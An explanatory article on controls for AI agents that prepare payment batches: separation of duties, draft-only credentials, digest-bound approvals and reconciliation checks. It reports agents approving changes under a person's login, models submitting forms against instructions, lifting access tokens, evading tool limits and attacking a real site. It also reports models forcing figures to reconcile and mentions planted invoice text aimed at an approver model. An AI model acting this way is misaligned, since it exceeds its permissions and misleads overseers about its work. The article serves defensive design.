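# Human review of large batches of actions prepared by an AI agent: separation of duties and reviewer visibility

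## What does a person approve when an AI agent prepares a batch of actions?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. An agent with access to a company's accounts system can read invoices, pick out those that are due and draw up the payments. An agent with access to a code repository can edit hundreds of files in one session. Many organisations require a person to approve the agent's work before it takes the last step. When there are hundreds or thousands of actions, that person often receives them as a batch, which is a set of actions prepared together and submitted for a single approval. The person or agent that draws up the batch is called the preparer, and the person who examines it and approves or rejects it is called the reviewer.

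One approval covers every action in the batch, including the ones the reviewer never opened. Clerks prepared payments in bulk for someone else to sign long before computers existed, and bookkeepers and bankers developed controls to deal with the same problem.

### Batches that agents prepare today

Supplier payments are the clearest current example. Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing corporate spending, reported in August that its Payment Batch Creation Agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks in production. The batches held 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, or about 171 payments and $1.4 million per batch. Coupa describes the agent as running the batches autonomously, but the trade publication PYMNTS reports in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* that a person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves. Coupa gave no figure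 for errors in the payments.

Agents also prepare companies' books. Garner Health, a healthcare company with nearly 750 employees and four accountants, uses Anthropic's model Claude for bank reconciliations and the monthly close, when accountants complete and correct the month's entries. Its finance chief, Jake Shuster, described this use in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*. A wrong journal entry (a line recording a transaction in the books) can end up in the financial statements, even though it doesn't move any money.

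An agent can also prepare refunds and customer messages in a batch, drafting a reply and a refund for each of a day's complaints and submitting the whole set to a supervisor. The company may recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot recall a message once the customer has read it.

In software, agents prepare changes to computer systems. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents such as Claude Code and Cline at work, 12 of them daily. They excluded tools that only auto-complete code, because they define an agent as something that plans and acts on its own. As an example of the harm an unchecked change can do, they cite an agent made by the coding platform Replit that erased databases.

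### One batch, from instruction to record

In this invented example, a company tells an AI agent to pay every approved invoice that falls due this week. The agent reads the invoices, confirms that each has its approvals, looks up the payment terms and the supplier's bank details, and adds each payment to a batch. The batch contains 2,000 supplier payments totalling £3,000,000, an average of £1,500 each, and ten of the payments are wrong.

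| Lines | What is wrong | What happens if the bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bank details swapped within two pairs of suppliers | Each of the four suppliers receives the money meant for the other member of its pair |
| 2 | One amount £4,000 too high, another £4,000 too low | One supplier receives too much and another too little, while the batch total stays the same |
| 2 | The company already paid these invoices last month | Two suppliers receive the same money twice |
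| 2 | The goods never arrived | The company pays for nothing |

All ten are silent errors, mistakes that trigger no warning or failed test. The account numbers are real and belong to suppliers the company knows, the amounts are plausible, and every line has an invoice. The other 1,990 lines are correct.

Once the agent has finished, it submits the batch for review. Commercial payment software already includes this step. In Coupa's system, according to the consultancy Sikich, a batch moves from draft to pending approval if the submission succeeds, and returns to draft if the submission fails or the reviewer rejects it. The screen loads payments 50 at a time, so the invented batch would take 40 loads to appear in full. Oracle's *Approving Payment Batches*, a help page for its accounting software, describes a similar process in which the approver receives an email and the system does not submit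 the batch for processing until somebody approves it.

A reviewer may also be able to change the batch. Oracle's *Approving, Rejecting, or Editing Payment Batches* describes routing in which designated approvers can edit, approve or reject a pending batch, and an approval passes it to the next approver, if there is one. An approver who changes a bank account number becomes the preparer of that line, which then has no independent review unless another person checks it.

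After the reviewer approves the batch, the release step sends the payment instructions to the bank, which moves the money. The company then records the payments in its ledger and marks the invoices as paid, and the bank statement provides an outside record of the same events. Approval and release are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse because one click may do both. The first is about whether the payments are right, and the second is about whether money should leave now. The reviewer's approval also means little if anyone can change the payment lines between approval and release.

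### Approving an action, a plan or a finished batch

A company could have the agent ask permission before every payment. The reviewer would then see the amount and recipient of each one. At 30 seconds a payment, reviewing 2,000 payments would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, and most of the saving from using an agent would be gone.

Approving the agent's plan takes a minute or two. The plan might be to pay all approved invoices due this week, to the accounts on the supplier list, in the amounts on the invoices. A sensible reviewer would approve it, but all ten errors could still occur. The two wrong amounts and the swapped bank details would be departures from the plan when the agent carried it out. The payments for undelivered goods could follow the plan exactly, because the plan relies on invoice approvals that somebody should not have given. Plan approval catches a bad instruction or a misunderstanding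 of the task, but it gives the reviewer no information about individual payments.

A reviewer of a finished batch has all 2,000 lines fixed in front of them before any action is taken. They could in principle inspect or look up everything needed to judge the result, but there is too much material, so they have to rely on totals, samples, exception reports or somebody's description of the contents. They formally approve the whole batch, though they have examined only the part or account of it that they were shown.

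Developers mix these approaches. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight among the people they interviewed: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. The developers preferred efficient oversight to perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still contain errors they don't cover. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, so the interviews show what experienced users do, but not how common each habit is.

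Kenneth Paqvalén of the accounting-software firm Aptitude similarly told CFO Upside that analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal for a person to approve and acting autonomously carry different risks and need different controls. Paqvalén would want people to approve AI-prepared journals before considering anything more autonomous.

### Four controls from bookkeeping and banking

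Separation of duties is the rule that no one person or program controls preparing, authorising, executing and recording the same action. City of Springfield's *Interesting facts about Internal Auditing*, a short history from a municipal audit office, places its probable origin before the fifteenth century, among auditors whom kings and merchants employed to prevent theft. The U.S. Congress wrote a full version into law on 2 September 1789, when it established the Treasury Department. The Treasurer could pay only after the Secretary had drawn a warrant for the payment, the Comptroller had countersigned it and the Register had recorded it, so a dishonest Treasurer needed the other three officers to go along. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the rule to computer security. They argued that military security concentrates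 on keeping secrets, whereas businesses mostly need their data to be correct, which they protect partly by dividing each transaction among different people. A workshop met that October to respond to their paper, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

Banks use a narrower form of the rule called maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle, in which one party enters a transaction and another must approve it. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder illustrated the same idea, which they called separation of privilege, with a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. They reasoned that a two-key mechanism is more robust than a single-key one because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. The protection depends on the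 second keyholder having a reason to turn the key, so a checker who approves whatever the maker enters adds little beyond a signature. Software designers have also disagreed about what counts as proper separation. Nash and Poland examined a widely used product for financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. When one of the parties is a program, enforcing separate roles depends on permissions and system design.

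Reconciliation means comparing the batch, or its results, with records that the preparer did not produce. Double-entry bookkeeping allows a basic internal check, because every transaction is recorded twice and the two sides must agree. Comparing the batch with somebody else's records is a stronger check. An auditing textbook by Wildman (1916) has a chapter on reconciling the bank account, just before the one on vouching, the auditor's check of entries against supporting documents. Clark and Wilson explained that computer systems still need this kind of comparison because a computer usually cannot directly observe whether its data match the world. A business therefore has different people record different parts of the same event. In a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice, and another authorises payment. In the invented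 batch, the two payments for undelivered goods look normal beside the invoices, but comparing them with an honest delivery record would reveal that the goods never arrived.

Release control decides when, and under what conditions, an approved action takes effect. The Treasurer of 1789 held the money but could not release it without the right papers, so the office was a release control as well as a separate duty. Citibank had a weak release control in August 2020, when it was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders interest while moving the principal to an internal account. According to *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, by the law firm Cadwalader, the bank's software released any payment as an external wire transfer unless staff overrode that default. Three people took part in a "six-eye" procedure for the transaction, but almost $900 million of principal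 still went out to the lenders. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended the opposite default 45 years earlier. They said a system should refuse an action unless somebody has explicitly permitted it, because a mistake then tends to stop an action, and people notice that quickly.

### An agent in the clerk's place

All four controls developed around human preparers, and an agent changes some of the conditions they relied on, most obviously volume. Coupa reports that one customer spent about $27 on AI credits in a week and saved an estimated $2,000 in staff costs. Preparing a payment now costs much less, but a person still takes as long to check one. When a clerk needed a week to assemble 2,000 payments, colleagues also had a week to notice something odd. An agent can deliver the same batch in an afternoon, and the reviewer may face another the next day.

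The clerk's slow work included some checks that nobody had written down. Someone who handles the same suppliers every month may remember already paying an invoice, or may have heard the warehouse complain about a missing delivery. An agent has only the records and instructions it receives, so if the company wants those checks to continue, somebody has to build them in. Whoever configures the agent therefore has influence over the batch. Dean Quiambao of the accounting firm Armanino told CFO Upside that companies should keep the employees who configure agents separate from those who approve the accounting results.

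An agent can also attach a clear reason to each of 2,000 lines and add an agent-written summary of the batch. Its explanation for a duplicate payment may read as smoothly as its explanation for a correct one. A clerk's notes are patchier, so the reviewer can see where to look from a query in the margin or a missing delivery number. Fluent text removes some of these cues, which may affect the catch rate, the share of errors put before reviewers that they detect. Researchers have measured catch rates in experiments.

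An agent can also repeat one mistake across a batch. A clerk copying bank details by hand tends to make scattered slips. But if an agent reads a supplier list in which one column has shifted down by a row, every supplier below the shift gets its neighbour's account number, and a single misreading becomes several hundred wrong payments. Clerks can also misunderstand an instruction and repeat the mistake, but rarely at that scale before anyone sees the result. A reviewer who compares a few lines with the supplier list can easily find such an error, because so many lines contain it. A reviewer who only looks for lines that differ from the rest may miss it, since the wrong lines all look alike. Comparing a few lines is less likely to catch the ten errors in the invented batch, which are unrelated and surrounded by 1,990 good payments.

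## Which duties should be separated, and how is the separation enforced?

A company can decide which duties in a payment batch to separate by asking, for each pair, what one person holding both could do alone. For example, someone who drafts and approves payments can pay a friend, and someone who sends the money and reconciles the bank account can steal some of it and explain away the shortfall. Under this test, the agent in the hypothetical batch of 2,000 payments holds one full duty and very little of the others.

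| Duty | What it involves for the batch | Who holds it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Choosing the invoices and drafting 2,000 lines | The agent | All of it |
| Authorising | Approving or rejecting the finished batch | A finance manager | Nothing |
| Executing | Sending the payment instructions to the bank | A release program under the treasury team | Nothing |
| Recording and reconciling | Entering payments in the ledger and comparing it with the bank statement | An accountant who did not approve the batch | Draft ledger entries |
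| Writing the agent's instructions | Setting its prompt, tools and rules | The owner of the payments process | Suggest changes |
| Changing reference data | Editing suppliers' bank details | A supplier-records clerk | Read the data |

Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, likewise told CFO Upside that permission to prepare or initiate a payment should not automatically bring authority to approve and execute it. PYMNTS ranks an agent's authority as a bigger risk than hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. An agent that can add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments combines powers that companies spent decades keeping separate.

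The agent may draft ledger entries because somebody can check them later, but it should not sign off on the reconciliation. If it pays an invoice twice, the bank statement and the agent's own list will both show two payments, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

The last two rows of the table matter more when an agent prepares the batches. Suppose somebody adds a sentence to the agent's prompt telling it to treat any invoice under £500 as approved. The agent will apply that instruction to every later batch, and the reviewer will see ordinary lines with real invoices behind them. If the person who changed the prompt also approves the batches, they can do all this alone. Dean Quiambao of Armanino wants companies to keep configuring and approving separate, and he told CFO Upside that somebody must also track changes to the technology. A company can store each version of the instructions,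 have a second person approve any new one, and record which version the agent used for each batch.

An agent that can edit reference data can produce the same result less visibly. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails the company a new bank account number. An agent that can read the mailbox and edit the supplier list might update the record and then draft a payment that matches it. A reviewer who compares the batch with the list would find nothing wrong. If the agent can only read the list, the request goes to a clerk, who can call the supplier on the number already on file.

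### The agent's own identity

Assigning separate roles does little if the computer systems cannot distinguish one role-holder from another. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes how Adam Manji, technical lead at the financial-technology start-up Bashi AI, found this problem when he audited his own account. For a period, each pull request (a proposed code change) from Bashi's engineers needed a second person's approval before it could merge into the shared code. During that period, a coding-agent session submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to his engineers' pull requests. Of the 263 merges that needed approval, 71 (27%) had no approval except one filed by an agent.

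GitHub, the service that hosts the code, logged each of those approvals as Manji's own. He had kept no record of which ones he had decided himself and which he had delegated, so even he could not tell them apart afterwards. More careful reviewing would not have fixed that record. Pipeline Mag recommends giving agents separate identities and denying them access to the settings that require approval. GitHub already prevents its own coding agent, Copilot, from approving in this way, but it cannot stop another company's agent that uses a person's login.

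The payment agent therefore needs its own account, with a named employee responsible for it. Its drafts then carry its name, and the payments system can refuse any approval from that account. The company also has to prevent the agent from using the approver's account. An agent running on a manager's computer may be able to use a session the manager left open, so approval should require something the agent cannot supply, such as a touch on a physical security key.

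### Credentials that can draft but cannot release

A credential is the password, key or token that proves to a computer system what its holder may do. The payment agent's credentials should let it read invoices and the supplier list, create a draft batch and submit it. They should not let it edit suppliers, approve a batch, instruct the bank or change its own permissions. The bank should accept payment instructions only from the release program.

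Draft-only credentials are safer than broad credentials with a written instruction not to release anything, though they cost more. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, contains several cases that count against relying on such an instruction. In one evaluation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in online forms but stop before the final submission. The model submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page, not because it rejected the instruction. A payment agent could make the same mistake with £3,000,000. If it had draft-only credentials, the mistaken click would produce an error message.

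Instructions also have gaps. On 18 July, the same model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days after the model sent it. In another case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy either failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

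An instruction can also be wrong about what the agent can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, in an earlier set of incidents, evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model then attacked a real company's website in four runs. A company that believes its agent cannot release payments should test this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to release a small payment.

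Withholding a permission from an agent works only as well as someone has checked for other routes to the same action. Search Engine Journal describes how Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, then used them to query the map's server directly. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit on their web tools. An agent inside a company might likewise find a release credential in a shared folder or an old script, so someone has to look for these credentials before the agent finds them.

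These cases come from evaluations and internal use, so a finance department cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent would overstep. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its response is still informative because it removed a permission, cutting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic also tested automatic blocking tools against the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them. The company added that training a model to behave well may not be enough without restricted access and monitoring. Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude made a similar point about accounting, telling CFO Upside that controls belong in the process and should not be "left to a prompt".

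Draft-only credentials leave one more risk, because a program with greater powers will later process what the agent wrote. On GitHub, that program can be a workflow, an automated job that can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the company treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so workflows do not run on its changes until a person approves them, although an administrator can switch this off. For payments, a similar precaution is a release program that accepts only plain fields, such as amount and account number, and rejects any file containing formulas, commands or settings.

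### An approval service outside the agent

Approval should take place in software that the agent cannot operate. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one design. When a task needs approval, the workflow pauses and sends a token, a code identifying the task, to a separate approval application. The reviewer logs in to that application and decides. The workflow continues only after the application, which holds the necessary credentials, returns the token with a yes or a no.

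AWS recommends that fixed rules determine which actions need approval. A language model making that decision from the same material the agent reads could be misled by text planted there, such as an invoice line describing the payment as routine and pre-approved. If no reviewer responds in time, the usual fallback is to block the action. The application should log who decided, when, and on what.

Whoever administers this service can switch the approval requirement off, so the administrator should be neither the agent nor the person who approves batches.

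### Tying the approval to the exact batch

An approval marked "batch 311: approved" does not show what the batch contained when it was approved. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are tying each authorisation to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot alter the transaction afterwards. A cryptographic digest can tie a single approval to these details for all the payments in a batch of 2,000.

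A digest is a short number that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same digest, a file with one changed character gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent submits the batch, and the approval service keeps a copy that the agent cannot edit.
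2. The service arranges the lines in a fixed order and format and calculates the digest.
3. The reviewer examines that copy and approves it. The service records the digest, the batch number, the time and the reviewer's identity, and signs the record with a key that the agent does not have.
4. Just before sending anything to the bank, the release program checks the signature and calculates the digest again from the file it is about to send. If the two digests differ, it sends nothing.

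Suppose line 1,204 pays a supplier £1,500 into an account ending 4471. After the reviewer approves the batch, the agent reads a late email and changes the account in the payments system's draft to one ending 4417. The batch still has 2,000 lines totalling £3,000,000, and the supplier's name is unchanged. A release program that looked only for the word "approved" would pay the new account, but one that recalculates the digest would get a different number and stop. The batch would then return to the reviewer, and a comparison program can identify the altered line so that the reviewer doesn't have to check the other 1,999 again.

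An honest correction also voids the approval. If the agent removes one of the duplicate payments after approval, someone has to approve the batch again. A company might therefore want to exempt small edits, but the change on line 1,204 moved only two digits, and it is hard to write an exemption that allows typing corrections but not a change like that one.

The file must also contain everything that determines where the money goes, including the bank account numbers. Some payments systems store a supplier code on each line and look up the account when making the payment. If somebody edited the supplier list after approval, the digest of those lines would stay the same, but the money would go to the new account. The release program should also accept each approval only once, because a second copy of an approved batch also has a valid digest.

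GitHub applies the same principle to code. If a project has turned on the relevant settings, GitHub dismisses a pull request's existing approval when somebody commits further changes to the code, and the pull request then needs a new review.

Some companies will want a standing approval that covers future payments of a certain kind. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if each one is narrow and revocable, but warns against any that cover a whole type of operation without limits. A revocable approval to pay £8,000 rent to one landlord's account every month meets that standard. If the approval covered all supplier payments, no one would review individual payments before they were made.

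None of these measures ensures that the batch is correct. If the reviewer approves the ten wrong payments in the invented batch, the digest guarantees only that the bank receives the payments as approved.

### Can the person who instructed the agent review the batch?

An accounts-payable manager who tells an agent to pay this week's invoices does not draft any of the payments in the batch. In that narrow sense, the agent is a separate preparer, and the manager could claim to be an independent reviewer.

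When a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request. Another reviewer must approve it before it can merge, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. A fuller version of the rule from GitHub explains that the requester can still record an approval, but it does not count towards the required number. During the agent's 2025 preview, GitHub did not let people approve a pull request at all if they had started it by assigning the task to Copilot.

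There are two reasons to have the requester review the agent's work first. They know what they wanted, so they are well placed to notice when the agent has misunderstood. A developer who closely reads code an agent wrote has also given it more scrutiny than many people give their own.

But a requester who reviews the batch brings the same assumptions that went into the request. The manager who asked for payment of all approved invoices assumed that approval meant the goods had arrived, and will probably assume so again when reviewing the two payments for undelivered goods. The requester may also be dishonest. A manager who enters a false invoice, tells the agent to pay everything due and then approves the result has committed fraud alone, though the log will show two parties. Separation of duties is meant to require a second person at that point, and an agent that simply follows the manager's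 instructions does not fill that role.

If a weekly batch runs on a schedule, the requester is whoever wrote the standing instructions. A reviewer can also become a requester during the review by telling the agent which account to use for a payment, which has the same effect as editing that line. A reviewer who only rejects the batch, for example because line 88 repeats last month's payment, remains independent.

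GitHub now also lets a project count Copilot's automated review as one of the required approvals, though the setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This raises the separate question of whether an AI model can serve as a checker.

### "The manager has agreed"

Agents often pass work to one another. One may draft the batch, another may correspond with managers, and a third may hand the file to the release program. At some point a message arrives stating that the finance manager has agreed.

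A relayed message that a manager approved the batch is only a report that an approval exists. It may be true, but its wording would be the same if it referred to yesterday's batch, to a conversation in which the manager said the first page looked fine, or to a forged email. The recipient should therefore look for the approval itself in the approval service's records. An agent may carry the signed record, because the release program can verify the signature without trusting the agent.

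*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models, gives general rules that apply here. Claude should take instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, the operator (the business that deploys the model) and the user. It should treat emails, documents, search results and anything returned by copies of Claude it directs as information, so it may take an instruction in an email into account but need not obey it. If part of a user's message is presented as coming from the operator without verification, Claude should be wary of giving it more trust than it gives the user.

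Under these rules, another agent's statement that the manager has agreed would not by itself authorise anything. The constitution also lets Claude be less wary of unverified requests for more caution, so a message that the manager has withdrawn approval could stop a batch before anyone confirms it. This asymmetry makes sense for payments, because a needless delay usually does less harm than a wrong transfer. However, the constitution describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way. The release program should therefore verify the manager's approval regardless of what the model does.

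A manager going on holiday can hand over authority properly by recording the delegation in the system. Virginia's state accounting system lets people delegate approvals only to a user in the same business unit who already holds the same approval role, according to the Cardinal Project's *Delegating Approvals in Cardinal Financials* (2026). UC San Diego's *Signature Authorization* also bars employees with delegated authority from approving payments to themselves or passing the authority on. An agent that relays a manager's agreement meets none of these conditions, because it has no approval role.

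### Teams too small to divide the work

Many companies do not have enough people to separate all these duties. Garner Health's four accountants would have to cover every duty in the table that the agent does not hold, alongside their other work. An agent makes the shortage slightly worse, because it takes over one duty but makes two others more important.

Three people can cover every row of the table if software prepares and releases the batches. One writes the agent's instructions and maintains the supplier list, another approves the batches, and the third reconciles the bank account. The first person could still put a false account on the supplier list, so the approver should receive a system-generated list of every change to bank details since the previous batch and confirm each change with the supplier.

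In a two-person accounting team, someone has to hold conflicting duties. Accountants then use compensating controls, which are checks that limit the damage one person can do when the roles can't be separated. The owner can receive bank statements directly from the bank and read them. An outside bookkeeper can do the monthly reconciliation. The bank can require a second login for payments above a set amount, and the accounts system can alert someone outside the accounting team whenever a supplier's bank details change. CFO Upside reports that Garner, for example, also employs three people in financial planning, who could read such alerts with little accounting knowledge.

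An alert about changed bank details can arrive before the payment leaves, but a monthly reconciliation covers only payments already made. At one batch a week, the company in the example could send four batches, worth £12 million in total, before the outside bookkeeper examined any of them.

A small team can also reserve its second person for the most important payments. Berkon would still require human approval, or several independent authorisations, for high-value or unusual transactions. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, and suggests stricter approval as the risk rises. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it would do little to catch the ten errors in the invented batch, because they involve familiar suppliers and plausible amounts.

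The technical measures need hardly any extra staff. A business with one finance employee can still give its agent a separate account, withhold the release credential from it and tie each approval to a digest. Those steps prevent the agent from making payments on its own, but the employee can still make them alone, so the owner or an outside accountant has to monitor the bank account.

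## What do reconciliation checks catch, and what do they miss?

To find the ten wrong payments, the company has to compare the batch with other records. A program can do most of this before the reviewer opens the batch. The easiest comparisons use one figure for the whole batch, and the most thorough check every line against several sources.

### Counts and totals

A control total is a count or sum over the whole batch, which the company compares with the same figure from another source. If the two figures differ, something has probably been lost, added or changed, according to an accounting textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. The simplest control total is a record count. If the company has 2,000 invoices to pay and the batch contains 1,998 lines, two payments are missing. The textbook treats a count as the bare minimum, because someone can replace one document with another without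 changing the count, and the count gives no information about the amounts.

A value total adds up the amounts, so it exposes a mistyped payment unless another error offsets it. In the invented batch, the two wrong amounts offset each other.

Suppose the agent supplies the list of invoices it worked from, which has 2,000 entries worth £3,000,000. The batch has the same count and value, so comparing the totals catches none of the ten errors. The swapped bank details change neither total, and the invoices already paid last month and those for undelivered goods are in both the list and the batch.

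A hash total is a sum of numbers that nobody would otherwise add together, such as account numbers. (It uses ordinary addition and is not a cryptographic hash.) If someone changes the last four digits of an account number from 4471 to 4417, the hash total falls by 54, while the number of payments and their total value stay the same. A program that compares the batch's hash total with one calculated from the supplier file would therefore detect the change. It would miss the four payments with swapped details, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives the same sum.

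A weighted total, which multiplies each supplier number by its account number and adds the results, can catch swapped accounts. Suppose supplier 12 has account 3340 and supplier 15 has account 7120. The correct total is 40,080 + 106,800 = 146,880. After a swap, it is 85,440 + 50,100 = 135,540. The difference is (12 − 15) × (3340 − 7120) = 11,340, and for any single swap it is zero only if the two suppliers share a number or an account. To calculate the correct total, a company needs a source that pairs each supplier with the right account. If it has one, it might as well compare the lines individually, which also identifies the wrong ones.

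Banks use these totals routinely. In the US, every batch sent through the Automated Clearing House network ends with a count of entries, totals for debits and credits, and an "entry hash", according to *ACH File Details*, a guide from Nacha, the network's rule-making body. The entry hash adds up the first eight digits of the receiving banks' routing numbers. It leaves out the customers' account numbers, so it does not change if a fraudster replaces a supplier's account with another at the same bank.

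### Citigroup's $81 trillion error

A total can still expose an error that two people have missed. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280 (The Irish Times, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, 2025). In mid-March, a sanctions screen had blocked four payments totaling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed it at the start of the next business day.

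Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later. The mistake was easier for the third employee to spot than for the checker, because an extra $81 trillion stands out in a balance. That was more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500, according to Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. Comparing the entry with the four original transactions, which totaled only $280, would have revealed the mistake before it posted.

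No money left the bank. Citi told Lake that "a payment of this size could not actually have been executed" and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. The error was between two of Citi's own ledger accounts, so it did not test those controls. Citi also declined to confirm the dollar amount, according to *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025). Its statement is plausible for $81 trillion, a sum no bank could pay, but Citi did send almost $900 million to Revlon's lenders by mistake in 2020.

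The same month, an employee in Citi's wealth division pasted an account number into the dollar amount field and almost moved about $6 billion. The bank found the error on the next business day (Gillespie, 2025, *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss*). A limit on the amount field could stop both kinds of mistake at entry. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, which the US Congress's audit office (GAO) publishes for checking computer systems, includes tests of whether a system rejects numbers outside an expected range.

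Neither a range limit nor a balance check would catch the ten errors, because every amount is plausible and the company's bank balance would fall by exactly the expected £3,000,000.

### Matching every line

A line-level match compares each item in the batch with its own source record. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong calls this one-for-one checking and says it identifies what is wrong, whereas a total shows only that something is wrong. The textbook also calls it expensive and recommends it only for small numbers of valuable transactions. That advice suits clerks comparing paper documents, but a program can compare 2,000 payments with four sets of records in seconds, so most of the cost now comes from investigating the mismatches.

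If the source records are accurate, four matches find all ten errors:

| Check | Compared with | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Count and value | The agent's invoice list | 0 |
| Sum of account numbers | The supplier file | 0 |
| Account number on each line | The supplier file | 4, the swapped bank details |
| Amount on each line | The invoices | 2, the wrong amounts |
| Earlier payment of the same invoice | The payment history | 2, the duplicates |
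| Evidence of delivery | The delivery records | 2, the undelivered goods |

One way to check for duplicates is a sequence check, which sorts documents by serial number and reports repeats and gaps. This works for purchase orders, which the company numbers itself, but not for invoices, which hundreds of suppliers number in their own ways. To find duplicate invoices, the company has to search its payment history for the same supplier, invoice number and amount. Searching only the current batch would miss both duplicates, because the first payments went out last month.

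An exact search can also miss a duplicate if the earlier invoice was recorded as "10472" and the supplier resends it as "INV-10472". A search for the same supplier and amount would find it, but would also flag recurring payments such as monthly rent. The GAO manual suggests that auditors watch someone try to get a duplicate past the system. A company can do this in a test copy of the system by submitting a paid invoice with a hyphen added to its number.

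The check for undelivered goods is usually part of a three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes how, before payment, US government staff traditionally compared the description of the goods, the quantities ordered, received and billed, the quality, and the price per unit. If a company orders 100 chairs at £40 each and receives 90, an invoice for £4,000 fails the match, and the company should pay £3,600.

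A three-way match checks whether the company owes the money, but it doesn't check the bank account that will receive the payment. Unless the system marks each delivery as paid for, the match may also pass an invoice the company has already paid, because the order and delivery were both real.

Services are harder to match because no warehouse receives them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Standard Accounts Payable Business Rules* set a minimum standard for services that does not require a receipt document in the financial system. Instead, the invoice's approval by the office running the programme counts as verification that the work took place. If that office approves an invoice for training that never happened, the check will not catch it.

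Some organisations also pay before they check for delivery. GAO describes a "fast pay" procedure for federal invoices of up to $25,000, in which staff verified delivery after authorising payment. It was limited to suppliers with a good record who had agreed to repair or replace faulty goods. Paying first can save time, but if the goods don't arrive, the organisation has to recover its money from the supplier. A delivery check before payment would have kept the money from being sent.

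### Dealing with mismatches

Some correct payments will fail a match, for example because a supplier sent an order in two deliveries or a clerk recorded a delivery under the wrong order number. If this affects 2% of the 1,990 correct lines, the program will flag about 40 of them alongside the ten errors. At three minutes each, examining these 50 lines takes two and a half hours, compared with more than 16 hours for a quick look at every line. But four out of five flagged lines will be correct, and a reviewer may start to assume that the next one is too.

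The GAO manual recommends holding rejected items until someone has researched and resolved the errors. Only authorised staff should be able to override a rejection, and only in circumstances the organisation has defined in advance. The system should log each override. The other payments can go ahead once the reviewer approves a new batch without the held items.

Mismatches can be sent back to the agent for correction. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on invented sets of invoices, bank statements and other business documents. The models had to write journal entries and a balance sheet, or report that the documents contradicted one another. In one experiment, a program calculated the balance sheet implied by a model's entries, compared it with the one the model had reported, and returned the differences for a single revision. The share of exactly correct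 balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models that received this feedback.

The same feedback made the models worse at identifying contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell by 52 percentage points, Qwen 3 235B's by 17 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13. The test contained only 23 contradictory sets, so the two smaller falls represent three or four cases each, and Gemini's was not statistically significant. Haiku's fall is harder to attribute to the small sample. The researchers think the feedback pushed the models to make the figures agree when they should have reported a contradiction.

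In the payment batch, an agent told that an invoice lacks a delivery record might attach the record of a similar delivery. The mismatch would disappear, but the company would still pay for goods it never received. The agent can gather documents for the person investigating but should not be able to clear the mismatch itself.

### Where the comparison figures come from

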